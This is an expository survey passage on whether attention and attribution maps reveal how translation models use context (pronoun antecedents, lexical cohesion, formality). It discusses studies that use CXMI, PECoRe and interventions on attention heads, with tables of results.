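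The models were small Transformers trained on TED talks and tested on German and French pronouns whose antecedent was one to five sentences back. One model concatenated the context with the current sentence. Another had separate encoders for the current sentence, the source context and the target context. A third was trained only on single sentences but tested on joined ones. The table shows the antecedents' share of the attribution and the models' accuracy on contrastive test sets.

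| Model | Share, German | Accuracy, German | Share, French | Accuracy, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 2.86% | 58% | 2.59% | 85% |
| Separate encoders | 0.07% | 43% | 0.25% | 75% |
| Trained on single sentences | 1.69% | 47% | 3.57% | 81% |

The model with separate encoders gave almost no attribution to the antecedents, and only 2 to 3% to the context as a whole. When Mohammed and Niculae replaced the context with random tokens, the model's BLEU score stayed at 23.7 for German and 36.9 for French. Its accuracy on pronouns was also no better with context than without. These results suggest that the model ignored its context, as the low attribution scores indicated.

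This doesn't contradict Voita and colleagues, whose separate encoder did help. Mohammed and Niculae joined the outputs of their encoders before passing them to the decoder, whereas Voita and colleagues used an attention layer with a gate. Mohammed and Niculae warn that other designs with several encoders might use context better.

The concatenation model's share of 2.86% is harder to interpret. Sentences in the German test set average about 8.5 tokens, so the current sentence and five context sentences come to roughly 100 tokens across both languages. If every token counted equally, two antecedent words, one in each language, would together receive about 2%. By this estimate, the antecedents stand out only slightly, even though context raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 58%.

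A larger share of attribution to the antecedent also doesn't mean a better translation. Antecedents received the largest share in the French test of the model trained on single sentences, which could barely translate joined sentences. Its BLEU score on TED talks was 36.2 for single sentences and 9.4 with context. Mohammed and Niculae therefore treat attribution to the antecedent and accuracy on pronouns as separate measures, and recommend reporting both.

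A coreference program had identified the antecedents in these tests, so Mohammed and Niculae repeated the French analysis with the words that translators had marked in SCAT. The shares were 1.03% for the concatenation model, 0.53% for the model with separate encoders and 1.25% for the model trained on single sentences. The models ranked in the same order as before, which Mohammed and Niculae take as support for using automatic annotations. But the concatenation model's lead over the model with separate encoders shrank from about tenfold to about twofold. An automatic coreference program may therefore be good enough to rank models, but not to measure how much they differ.

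### Antecedents in large language models

The same researchers, Mohammed and Niculae, then studied large language models in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024). They gave each of five models two earlier sentence pairs as context and forced it to write the reference translation up to the pronoun. They then measured the antecedents' share of the attribution with input erasure, which removes parts of the input, and with ALTI-Logit, a version of ALTI that explains the score of the next token.

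Both methods gave the antecedents the smallest share in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the two best translators of the five. In TowerInstruct, though, the context as a whole received the largest share. Mohammed and Niculae infer that translation models need further training to focus on the relevant parts of the context. But they report no striking differences or clear patterns between the models, so the ranking alone is weak support for their inference.

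Another of their experiments tested almost directly whether the models depended on the antecedent. They replaced the antecedent in the context with a random word of the same part of speech but a different gender, then counted how often the models still produced the original pronoun in their own translations. The next table gives this accuracy for the five models and for a small encoder-decoder model trained on joined sentences.

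| Model | German, original | German, replaced | French, original | French, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 29.6% | 21.8% | 36.7% | 25.4% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 30.7% | 27.1% | 39.5% | 29.3% |
| TowerBase 7B | 28.9% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| ALMA 7B | 30.6% | 25.6% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 22.1% | 34.0% | 24.8% |
| Small encoder-decoder | 56.2% | 53.5% | 65.0% | 57.7% |

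If a model always followed the antecedent's gender, replacing the antecedent would change the pronoun and reduce this accuracy to almost zero. Instead, accuracy fell by between 2.7 and 11.3 points, so most of the correct pronouns did not depend on the antecedent alone. They may still have depended on the context, since articles and adjectives that agreed with the original noun could remain in place. A random replacement can also make the sentence nonsensical, and disregarding the replacement may then be reasonable.

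EuroLLM was one of the two models with the smallest share of attribution on the antecedent, but in both languages, replacing the antecedent affected it more than it affected any other model in the table. In French, the two models with the smallest antecedent shares had the two largest falls after the replacement. This suggests that a small antecedent share is poor evidence that one model depends on the antecedent less than another, though it isn't a strict test of the maps because the experiments used different amounts of context.

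The low accuracy of the large models should also be interpreted cautiously. The count misses correct pronouns that appear in a different place than in the reference, and most of these models belong to the Llama 2 generation of 2023. On the contrastive German test, where the model only has to rank the translations, Mohammed and Niculae reported 51.4% for EuroLLM-9B. Maka and colleagues later reported 83.1% for the much smaller EuroLLM-1.7B with one sentence of context. Mohammed and Niculae left out the 2,400 of the 12,000 examples that have the antecedent in the current sentence, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if the smaller model had got all 2,400 right, it would have needed about 79% on the rest. Differences in prompts and scoring probably matter as well.

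*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models translate better when they reason in writing. The choice of pronoun in the translation can then depend on the model's written statement that "it" refers to "the report", so a map over the input alone may give the antecedent little weight.

### Changing the pronoun and keeping the rest

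More recent studies examine a related problem within single sentences. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", "she" refers to the librarian, so "the librarian" should be translated into Italian as the feminine *la bibliotecaria*. With "he", it should be the masculine *il bibliotecario*. Here the pronoun determines the noun's gender, the reverse of the subtitle example.

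*Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) tests three encoder-decoder models on pairs of sentences that differ only in one pronoun. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets the gender right in both sentences, so a model that always chose the masculine would get no pairs right, even though it would be right for about half the sentences. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with three 7-billion-parameter language models.

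| Model | Sentences correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase 7B | 47.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 58.6% | 36.7% |

In most pairs, then, the pronoun did not lead the model to the correct gender in both sentences. Many of the correct translations probably came from a default gender or a stereotype. TowerInstruct did much better than TowerBase, which suggests that instruction tuning (training on examples of tasks and suitable responses) helped it use the pronoun. But TowerInstruct was no better than mBART, an older and smaller model.

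The 2025 study also examined attention from the profession noun to the pronoun in the three encoder-decoder models. All three encoded gender to some extent. Attention to feminine pronouns was concentrated and specialised, while attention to masculine pronouns was more diffuse. Yet the models handled "he" better than "she", the opposite of what one might expect from the maps alone. On the full test set, mBART chose the correct gender for 83.2% of masculine cases and 46.5% of feminine ones. The gap was wider in OPUS-MT, with 70.1% and 20.6%.

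The encoder maps may still accurately show what the encoder did. The encoder could have passed the feminine gender on to the vector for "librarian", and the decoder could have chosen the masculine form anyway. Replacing "she" with "he" tests the whole path from the pronoun to the Italian word, whereas an encoder map covers only the first part.

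## Whether maps reveal lexical cohesion and other uses of context

Replacing a noun and checking whether the pronoun changes is a workable test because people know which noun the pronoun refers to. With lexical cohesion, there is rarely one word that the map should highlight. Suppose a document mentions a report six times, and the first five translations say *rapport*. If the model writes *rapport* again, the choice may depend on all five earlier uses, and removing any one of them would change little. It may also depend on the English word "report", or on other words that show what kind of document it is.

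The model might also have written *rapport* without any context, because it is a common translation. An attention head that links repeated words would still give the earlier *rapport* a dark cell. So one has to find out whether the context affected the word at all before asking which earlier words a map highlights.

### Measuring the effect of context on a word

Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, proposed a measure called conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). It compares the probability a model gives to a reference translation with and without context, averaged over $N$ sentences:

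$$\text{CXMI}\approx-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{q(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{q(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)},C^{(i)})}.$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the source sentence, $y^{(i)}$ its reference translation, $C^{(i)}$ the context and $q$ the model's probability. The value is positive if context makes the references more probable. The same model, trained to translate both with and without context, computes both probabilities. If two models were used, part of the difference could come from their training.

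A follow-up by largely the same group, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), applies the measure to single words and calls the result P-CXMI:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(i)=-\log\frac{q(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{q(y_i\mid y_{<i},x,C)},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words of the translation before word $i$. Suppose a model is about to translate "report", and the context changes the probabilities of two French words but no others.

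| Next word | Probability without context | Probability with context | P-CXMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *rapport* | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| *compte* (as in *compte rendu*) | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |

In this case the context changed the choice. If the probability of *rapport* had gone from 0.60 to 0.80, P-CXMI would be 0.29, and the model would probably have written *rapport* even without the context. P-CXMI can also be high when the context didn't decide the word. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives 2.30, although the model would almost never choose the word at either probability.

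### Cohesion, formality, verb forms and ellipsis

*When Does Translation Require Context?* used P-CXMI on TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, with small Transformers that received up to three earlier target sentences. For French, the average P-CXMI was 0.021 for pronouns and 0.010 for nouns, which means context raised their probabilities by about 2% and 1%. For German nouns, it was −0.010. Such small averages don't show the few words for which context matters a lot, so the researchers also examined the individual words with the highest values and sorted them by hand.

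They found five kinds of word whose translation depends on context: ambiguous pronouns and words affected by lexical cohesion, formality, verb form or ellipsis. In a Chinese example of lexical cohesion, the English first mentions the "HIV virus" and then just "the virus", while the translation repeats the full Chinese term. For formality, a French speaker who has said *votre fille* ("your daughter") should go on to say *votre nièce* ("your niece"), not *ta nièce*. Verb forms depend on context because English has one simple past tense where Spanish has several forms. With ellipsis, English can follow "They're the ones who know" with "I don't", but Turkish has to repeat the verb "know".

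The paper also introduces a program that tags such words automatically. It tags a word for cohesion if the same pair of source and target words has occurred at least three times earlier in the document. Native speakers of eight languages checked samples and found that 99 to 100% of these tags followed the rule. But a word can follow the rule without needing context. For example, the program would tag "virus" in a talk that repeats it often enough, even though a translator wouldn't need the earlier mentions to choose the French *virus*.

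A contrastive test set comes closer to measuring dependence. Fernandes and colleagues used one that Bawden and colleagues wrote by hand in 2018, with 200 English-French examples for pronouns and 200 for cohesion. A model that ignores the context can get only half of them right. The table gives the accuracy of models pretrained on about 104 million sentence pairs.

| Context | Pronouns | Cohesion |
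|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Previous French sentence | 86.8% | 56.8% |
| Previous English and French sentences | 85.7% | 64.3% |

Without pretraining, cohesion accuracy stayed at 50 to 51% while pronoun accuracy reached 68 to 72%, so these models had learned to use context for pronouns but hardly at all for cohesion. If a map from one of them had highlighted an earlier *rapport*, it would have suggested a use of context for which the test showed no evidence.

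Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether CXMI was higher for examples in which context turned a wrong choice into a right one. The correlation was 0.32 for pronouns and 0.21 for cohesion. Both correlations are weak, partly because CXMI covers every word in the sentence while the test concerns only one. A high CXMI for a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model handled cohesion.

Quality scores for whole texts are even less sensitive. In the survey *Beyond the Sentence*, Appicharla and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mohammed and Niculae gave large language models random context. The automatic scores hardly changed, which Appicharla and colleagues take as a sign that the models did not use context properly. They may be right, but such scores would also hardly change if a few word choices were inconsistent.

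### Source context or target context

Fernandes and colleagues compared source and target context by training one English-German model with up to four previous English sentences and another with up to four previous German ones. The first sentence of context increased CXMI the most. Each further sentence added less, and longer context reduced the gain in the English-context model without pretraining. The models used target context slightly more than source context. The difference was clearer after pretraining, when the English-context model barely used its context. English-French results were similar.

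The masking experiments on SCAT, a set of pronoun examples that translators annotated, suggest the opposite. Yin and colleagues' original model lost 17.0 percentage points of accuracy when they masked the English context and 11.9 when they masked the French. Compared with no context, the French context alone added 0.2 points, the English context alone added 5.3, and both together added 17.2. The joint gain is about three times the sum of the separate gains, which is consistent with the model combining information from the two languages.

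The two studies measured different things. CXMI covers all the words of the reference translation, most of which are unrelated to pronouns. It also rises when a likely word becomes still more likely, whereas accuracy in the SCAT test changes only if the other pronoun becomes the more likely one. Fernandes and colleagues' models were also trained to use context in one language, while Yin and colleagues' model was trained with context in both and then tested with half of it masked. Its French context might have been more useful if the model had been trained to rely on it alone.

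Yin and colleagues suggest another reason why their model relied on English while the translators relied on French. The translators were choosing between two finished translations, but the model had been trained to translate, and someone translating may pay more attention to the source. Neither study shows that one language matters more in general. For cohesion, adding the previous English sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points in the table above, but this is only about 15 of the 200 examples.

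### PECoRe, step by step

CXMI can show that context affected a word but not which context words were responsible. Sarti and colleagues designed PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) to show both.

The first step looks for output words that depend on context. The model translates a sentence with its context, and in one example it writes *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they"). The researchers then remove the context and make the model process the same French words again. After *Sont-*, it now prefers the masculine *ils*. At every position they compare the two sets of probabilities, for instance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

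$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{w}P_{\text{ctx}}(w)\log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(w)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(w)}.$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so in the "report" example it includes both the rise in the probability of *rapport* and the fall in that of *compte*. It comes to $0.6\log 2+0.1\log 0.25\approx0.28$. PECoRe marks a word as context-sensitive if its score is well above the average for the sentence.

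Using the same French words in both runs isolates the direct effect of context on each word. In one example, context led the model to translate "goods" as the masculine *biens* instead of the feminine *marchandises*, and "taxed" changed from *taxées* to *taxés* to agree. PECoRe marked only *biens*. Once *biens* is in the sentence, the model can predict the masculine ending without the context.

For each marked word, the second step scores the context words by how strongly a slight change in their embeddings would alter the shift. This is a form of contrastive attribution. Sarti and colleagues tried it with two measures of the shift, the difference between the word's probability with and without context, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The difference gives the same scores as the word's ordinary probability, because the probability without context doesn't depend on the context words and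 so has zero gradient with respect to them. The probabilities without context do affect the scores from the divergence, because they determine how much each alternative word counts.

Both versions use the length of the gradient, so they can't show whether a context word favoured the chosen translation or counted against it. The final output is a list of pairs, each with a translated word and a context word that PECoRe identifies as influencing it.

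### Attention and gradients on annotated examples

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on SCAT+, 250 examples they carefully selected from SCAT, and on DiscEval-MT, 400 examples by Bawden and colleagues. Sarti and colleagues marked the relevant context words in DiscEval-MT themselves. In one pair of examples, "Hand me that bow" follows either a question about shooting or an offer to help with wrapping, so "bow" should be translated as *arc* (the weapon) or *ruban* (the ribbon). Two annotators agreed on 90% of the context words for such lexical choices. This agreement is high, but the examples were written to contain a clear cue, and cohesion in ordinary documents often lacks one.

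The models were a small and a large version of OpusMT, which translates a single language pair, and the multilingual mBART-50. Sarti and colleagues trained them further on 242,000 English-French examples with up to four sentences of context, and then on pronoun examples from SCAT. They counted a translation as correct if it contained the expected word. The next table shows how often the large OpusMT model was correct, and how often it was correct only when given the context.

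| Test examples | Correct with context | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|
| SCAT+, pronouns | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, lexical choice | 38% | 10% |

About three quarters of the correct lexical choices would have been correct without context, so the model may not have used context to make them. A study that judged maps on every correct translation would mostly test them on words for which there may be no use of context to reveal.

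In the first step, the Kullback-Leibler divergence found the annotated words at least as well as P-CXMI did. The share of total gradient on the context was poor at finding them. A word can therefore have a large share of its attribution on earlier sentences without depending on them more than other words do, which is a reason for caution about the context shares in Mohammed and Niculae's studies. Some apparent errors were correct detections. The method marked *votre* and *toi* ("you") because their formality matched earlier sentences, but the annotators had marked only gendered pronouns.

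In the second step, Sarti and colleagues compared the two gradient versions with average attention and with the single attention head that best matched the annotations in each dataset. They first supplied the correct context-sensitive words, then repeated the test with the words PECoRe had found itself. The best head's score fell the most in the second test. The gradient versions were the most robust across datasets, although results varied widely between examples.

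Sarti and colleagues infer that a head suited to one use of context may not suit others. This is likely because they chose the head in hindsight for matching the annotated words, which gave it no such advantage on words that nobody had annotated. Someone inspecting a new translation wouldn't know which head to choose. But part of the drop in scores may come from incomplete annotations. If PECoRe marks *votre* and a map correctly points to an earlier *vous*, the map's score falls when the annotations list only the cue for a pronoun's gender. All these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

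All the methods found the marked context words more easily in models trained with source context only. Sarti and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models use context less well when there is a lot of it. Chance may also contribute, because a model without target context has roughly half as many context words for a method to choose from. The models with source context only were not better, since on SCAT+ 41% of the translations from the large OpusMT model of this kind depended on context, compared with 58% for the version with both source and target context.

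### From a clock time to a score

Annotated examples contain only the uses of context that someone thought to look for. Sarti and colleagues therefore also applied PECoRe to short, unannotated passages from English Wikipedia, using a stricter threshold of two standard deviations above the sentence average.

In one passage, a sports tournament "kicked off at 10:00 am", and the next sentence reports that South Africa beat Zambia 26-00. Without context, mBART-50 translated the score as "26". With context, it wrote "26:00", as if the score were a time of day. PECoRe marked the new ending as context-sensitive and linked it to "10:00" in the earlier sentence. No standard test set covers this kind of mistake. The difference between the two translations is strong evidence that context changed the score, but the link to "10:00" is less certain because it rests on gradients. Replacing the time with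 "ten in the morning" and translating the passage again would test that link directly.

The second example is a success. A passage about stars mentions their "rotation", which mBART-50 translated into Turkish with a form of *rotasyon*. When "rotation" appeared again in the next sentence, the model translated it as *döngü* ("loop") without context and as *rotasyon* with context. PECoRe linked the second choice to the earlier *rotasyonları* ("their rotations"). This version of mBART-50 had not been specially trained to use context.

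The same Turkish sentence contains another repetition that PECoRe did not mark. The first sentence uses the Azerbaijani word *ulduz* for the stars. Without context, the model translated "star" in the second sentence with the correct Turkish word, *yıldız*, but with context it switched to *ulduz*. PECoRe may have missed this because its threshold depends on the other words in the sentence. Suppose one of 20 words has a score of 1.0, another has 0.4 and the rest have 0.02. The threshold is then about 0.54, so the second word goes unmarked even though its score is 20 times that of an ordinary word.

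*Ulduz* also shows that a model can be consistent and wrong. In another passage, mBART-50 had translated "reindeer" as *renards* ("foxes"). When it translated the next sentence without context, it correctly wrote *rennes*, but with context it repeated *renards*. A map that linked the two uses of *renards* would be correct about the model and would help a developer trace how the error had spread. A measure of plausibility could still count the map as a success, because annotators expect a repeated word to be highlighted.

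These were selected examples from models released by 2021. Sarti and colleagues also tried PECoRe on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They asked it for the age of an invented church that, according to the supplied text, dated from 1877. The model answered "143 years old (built in 1877)". PECoRe linked "1877" to the date in the text, but it linked the incorrect "143" to the instruction to answer in a few words. It is hard to tell from this whether the model produced the age without using the date or the gradients failed to show that it used the date.

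### Which words need context in human translations

If people knew which words generally require context, they could check whether a model's maps show context use in the right places. Appicharla and colleagues try to provide this baseline in *Which Tokens Need Context?* (June 2026), a word-alignment study of human translations. They call the number of target words linked to a source word its fertility. If a word's fertility falls when they add another source sentence, they interpret the drop as responsibility for the translation shifting to the context. The table gives the average reductions.

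| Words | German-English, previous / random sentence | English-German, previous / random sentence | English-Hindi, previous / random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 13.4% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 7.4% | 11.5% / 11.5% |
| Nouns | 4.6% / 2.8% | 5.6% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 4.0% |
| All function words | 6.7% / 4.8% | 8.4% / 5.7% | 7.1% / 6.7% |
| All content words | 4.8% / 2.9% | 5.1% / 3.0% | 6.5% / 4.5% |

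Proper nouns hardly changed, with reductions of 0 to 2% for the previous sentence. Appicharla and colleagues conclude that function words, especially pronouns, depend on context more than content words do.

Random sentences can't help with a translation, but they also produced reductions, which weakens this conclusion. Subtracting those reductions leaves 1.9 points for both function words and content words in German-English, 2.7 and 2.1 points respectively in English-German, and 0.4 and 2.0 in English-Hindi. The difference between the two groups mostly disappears, and in English-Hindi it reverses. The following sentence also reduced the fertility of pronouns about as much as the previous one did, although antecedents usually come before the pronoun.

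Fertility is also the wrong measure of cohesion, because it counts links regardless of which word the translator chose. "Report" has one link whether the French is *rapport* or *dossier*, so choosing *rapport* to match an earlier sentence would not change the count.

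## What happens when attention heads are changed

Replacing a word in the context tests every route from that word to the translation at once, so to test a single attention head, researchers have to set its weights directly and check whether the translation changes. Mąka and colleagues did this for every head in two translation models, using pronouns with known antecedents.

Mąka and colleagues used two models. OPUS-MT is a small English-German Transformer with six layers and eight heads for each kind of attention. The other model, a 600-million-parameter version of the multilingual NLLB-200, has twelve layers and sixteen heads. Both originally translated single sentences, so the researchers trained them further on TED talks, with earlier sentences in both languages joined to the current one. They trained one version of OPUS-MT with up to one earlier sentence, another with up to three, and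 a version of NLLB-200 with one.

The German tests used Müller and colleagues' contrastive test set, and the French tests used the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset, which has 14,000 examples. Before their heads were changed, the context-aware models scored the right German pronoun above the wrong ones in 78 to 79% of cases, and NLLB-200 did so for French in 92%.

They examined five links through which the antecedent could influence the pronoun.

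| Link | Kind of attention | In the "report" example |
|---|---|---|
| Source pronoun to source antecedent | Encoder self-attention | "it" to "report" |
| New pronoun to source antecedent | Cross-attention | *il* to "report" |
| New pronoun to source pronoun | Cross-attention | *il* to "it" |
| New pronoun to the step that predicted the translated antecedent | Decoder self-attention | *il* to the position of *son*, where the model predicts *rapport* |
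| New pronoun to the translated antecedent as input | Decoder self-attention | *il* to *rapport* |

For each head and link, the researchers measured the average attention weight, its correlation with correct answers, and the change in accuracy when they forced the weight up or down.

### Forcing a share of attention

The intervention changes the scores that enter the softmax. Suppose the pronoun's row contains $k$ selected tokens, such as the pieces of the antecedent, and let $R$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens. If every selected token gets the same new score $\tilde s$, their combined share of the attention is

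$$C=\frac{k\,e^{\tilde s}}{k\,e^{\tilde s}+R}.$$

Multiplying out gives $k\,e^{\tilde s}(1-C)=CR$, and therefore

$$\tilde s=\log\left(\frac{C}{k(1-C)}\,R\right).$$

With one selected token, $C=0.5$ and $R=4$, the new score is $\log 4$. Its exponential is 4, so the token's weight is $4/(4+4)=0.5$, as intended. A weight of 0.99 requires a score of $\log 396$, or about 5.98. The other tokens keep their scores, so their weights all change by the same factor.

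### Heads that attend and heads that matter

Mąka and colleagues set each share to 0.01 and to 0.99, then sorted the heads by their attention and by the change in accuracy. They called a head irrelevant if it did not attend to a link and changing its share did not affect accuracy. The other kinds are below. "Decoder head 6-4" means head 4 in layer 6 of decoder self-attention.

| Attends to the link? | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.99 | Example |
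|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Falls | Rises | OPUS-MT decoder head 6-4 |
| Yes | Falls | No gain | NLLB-200 decoder head 9-9, German |
| Yes | No loss | Rises | NLLB-200 cross-attention head 8-9, German (weak attention, small gain) |
| Yes | No loss | No gain | NLLB-200 encoder head 12-4 |
| No | Little change | Rises | OPUS-MT encoder head 2-8 |

Decoder head 6-4 had the largest effect in OPUS-MT. Reducing its attention to the step that predicted the antecedent lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Raising that attention to 0.99 increased accuracy by 5.2 points in the version with one context sentence and 7.2 in the version with three. The input at that step is often an article, which can show gender in German, so the head may not depend on the noun alone.

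Many heads with sensible-looking maps had no such effect. At least six cross-attention heads in OPUS-MT linked the German pronoun to the English one, but only changes to 5-1 and, to a lesser extent, 5-2 affected accuracy. In NLLB-200, encoder head 12-4 linked English pronouns to their antecedents for both German and French translation, but changing it affected neither. The same was true of three more encoder heads for French. Mąka and colleagues suggest that such heads serve purposes other than choosing pronouns.

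Other heads did not attend to the antecedent, but forcing them to do so improved performance. Encoder head 2-8 in OPUS-MT added up to 2 points, and decoder head 10-6 in the context-aware NLLB-200 added 3 in German.

The correlation between a head's attention and correct answers only partly predicted the effect of changing that head. Some heads with low correlations had a large effect, which is possible because a head that gives the antecedent the same weight in every example can't correlate with anything, even if the model relies on it. Decoder head 9-9 had the highest correlation of any head in NLLB-200 for German, and reducing its attention lowered accuracy in that language. In French it also attended to the antecedent, but changing it had no effect.

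### Reading the heatmap again

A dark cell linking "it" to "report" in the attention map of NLLB-200's encoder head 12-4 is weak evidence that the model used this link to choose *il*. Across the French test set, the model chose pronouns equally well without the link.

Some heads help only when they are forced to attend to the antecedent. The heatmap correctly shows pale cells for these heads, because little information about the antecedent passes through them in the unmodified model. The gains from forcing them show that later layers could use this information if it arrived, which is useful to a developer but doesn't explain an existing translation. Testing whether a model depends on an attention weight requires reducing the weight rather than raising it.

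### Making the change permanent

Forcing a weight requires giving the model the antecedent's position. Mąka and colleagues therefore trained selected heads to attend to the antecedent without that information, using 8,347 pronoun examples from the TED talks. Yin and colleagues had trained attention on translators' marks, but Mąka and colleagues trained each head to match its own scores after forcing. They updated only that head's query and key parameters. The table gives accuracy on the German test set.

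| OPUS-MT version | Unchanged | Decoder head 6-4, forced | Decoder head 6-4, trained | Cross-attention head 5-1, forced | Cross-attention head 5-1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 81.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| One context sentence | 78.4% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Three context sentences | 79.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The single-sentence model gained the most from training, 5.0 points, and was tested only on examples with the antecedent in the same sentence as the pronoun. The context-aware versions gained at most 3.7 points. BLEU scores barely changed, so the training did not noticeably harm translation in general.

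With three context sentences, training head 6-4 produced less than half the gain that forcing it did. Mąka and colleagues suggest two reasons. Only about a fifth of the training examples had an antecedent two or more sentences back, and the vectors that reach the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent.

### What a forced weight can't show

An attention weight of 0.99 may put a head in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. In the earlier example, suppose the selected token originally had a weight of 0.2 and the other tokens shared 0.8. Raising its weight to 0.99 leaves 0.01 for the others, so each contributes an eightieth of what it did before. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of those contributions rather than the extra attention to the antecedent. Mąka and colleagues ignored drops in accuracy at 0.99 for this reason.

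Gains in accuracy are easier to interpret than losses, because a random disturbance is unlikely to favour the correct pronoun. But the German test set contains equal numbers of *er*, *sie* and *es*, so a disturbance that merely weakened a bias towards *es* could also raise accuracy. Forcing the same head to attend to an unrelated noun would help rule this out.

Reducing the antecedent's share also increases the weight on everything else. As a check, Mąka and colleagues gave every token in the pronoun's row the same weight. The results matched those at 0.01, so the losses are less likely to have come from the particular way they redistributed the weight.

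Other heads may also compensate, much as *son* can reveal the gender when *rapport* is missing. Mąka and colleagues tested pairs of helpful heads by forcing both to 0.99 and comparing the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains. If two heads add 3 and 2 points separately but 4 together, their gains overlap by 20%. The overlap was typically below 20% in German and between 15 and 26% in French, so these heads mostly helped in different ways. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads that attended without effect were compensating for each other. Testing that would require reducing several of them at once.

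### The same test on large language models

In September 2026, Maka and colleagues extended the method to four language models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Testing every head and link in EuroLLM-9B on the German set would have taken an estimated 5,824 GPU hours. They reduced this to 175 by first computing how a small increase in each attention weight would affect the margin between the correct and incorrect pronouns, then testing only the most promising 3%. Gradients based on the correct pronoun alone were almost useless for finding the helpful heads.

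Their results agree with the 2024 study. In EuroLLM-1.7B, head 14-9 strongly linked the translated pronoun to the English one, but increasing this attention did not improve accuracy. Maka and colleagues tried attention shares from 0.01 to 0.99, and none significantly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the lack of improvement was not because the head's attention was already at the best level. They suspect that the head is dispensable because other heads, such as 15-9, make the same link.

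Some heads did improve accuracy. Forcing head 19-4 added 2.8 points in German, and training it added 2.7. Head 21-15 added 3.6 points when forced but only 1.0 after training. These are averages, and for individual examples the gradient sometimes changed sign as the share of attention on the antecedent rose, so more attention can help up to a point and then do harm. A head that improves accuracy overall may therefore make a particular translation worse.

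Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on grammar, using four heads in GPT-2 small that are known to attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The woman by the window is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "window" and compared the probabilities of "amused" and "dusty" as the next word. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as it does after "The woman is", and 0 means it behaves as it does after "The window is". Over 46 such sentences, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

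In 12% of their simulations, forcing four random heads had a larger effect on this score than forcing the subject heads, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a measure covering the whole vocabulary, this happened in 3.5% of simulations, which is marginal evidence that they are special. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the network holds information about the subject elsewhere, or that the heads mattered mainly earlier in training. The vector at "window" may also contain information from "woman", in which case forcing attention onto "window" wouldn't fully hide the subject.

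The results for coreference are more favourable to attention maps. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model tends to continue with "them". They replaced individual heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which Mary has a bike instead of a sister, which makes "them" unlikely. Two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effect on the probability of "them". Both attended mainly to the words for the people the pronoun would refer to, and one also attended to the word "and".

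This is consistent with the translation studies, which also found a few influential heads that attended to the antecedent. Dang and colleagues searched for influential heads first and inspected their maps afterwards, so they couldn't tell how many heads have equally convincing maps but no influence. They also replaced each head's whole output, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. For one of the layer-23 heads, replacing the query at the last word made no difference, while replacing the key and value vectors at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". The effect may therefore have come partly from the value vectors.

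Studies of translation as a whole find that few heads matter but don't always agree on which ones. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-2-7B translate single words and found that fewer than 5% of its heads had a substantial effect. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random ones changed it by no more than 2%. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences and distinguished heads that set the output language from heads that preserve meaning. After they disabled the 1% of heads in Gemma-3-12B most important for the output language, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English.

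Lasnier and colleagues also repeated their analysis on LLaMA-2-7B. They recovered four of the five heads that Zhang and colleagues had ranked highest, but the top one, head 8 in layer 31, had almost no effect in their test. Zhang and colleagues had compared prompts that named the target language with prompts that said "Nothing" instead, while Lasnier and colleagues altered the example translations in the prompt. A head's measured importance therefore depends on which prompts are compared.

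*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that changing the leading heads in Llama-3.1-8B had much larger effects when the model chose between a correct and an incorrect translation than in control tasks, where it only had to copy a sentence or neither option was correct. Even on a fixed task, the method in *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which grades heads as helpful, interfering or irrelevant, can give the same head different grades on different runs.
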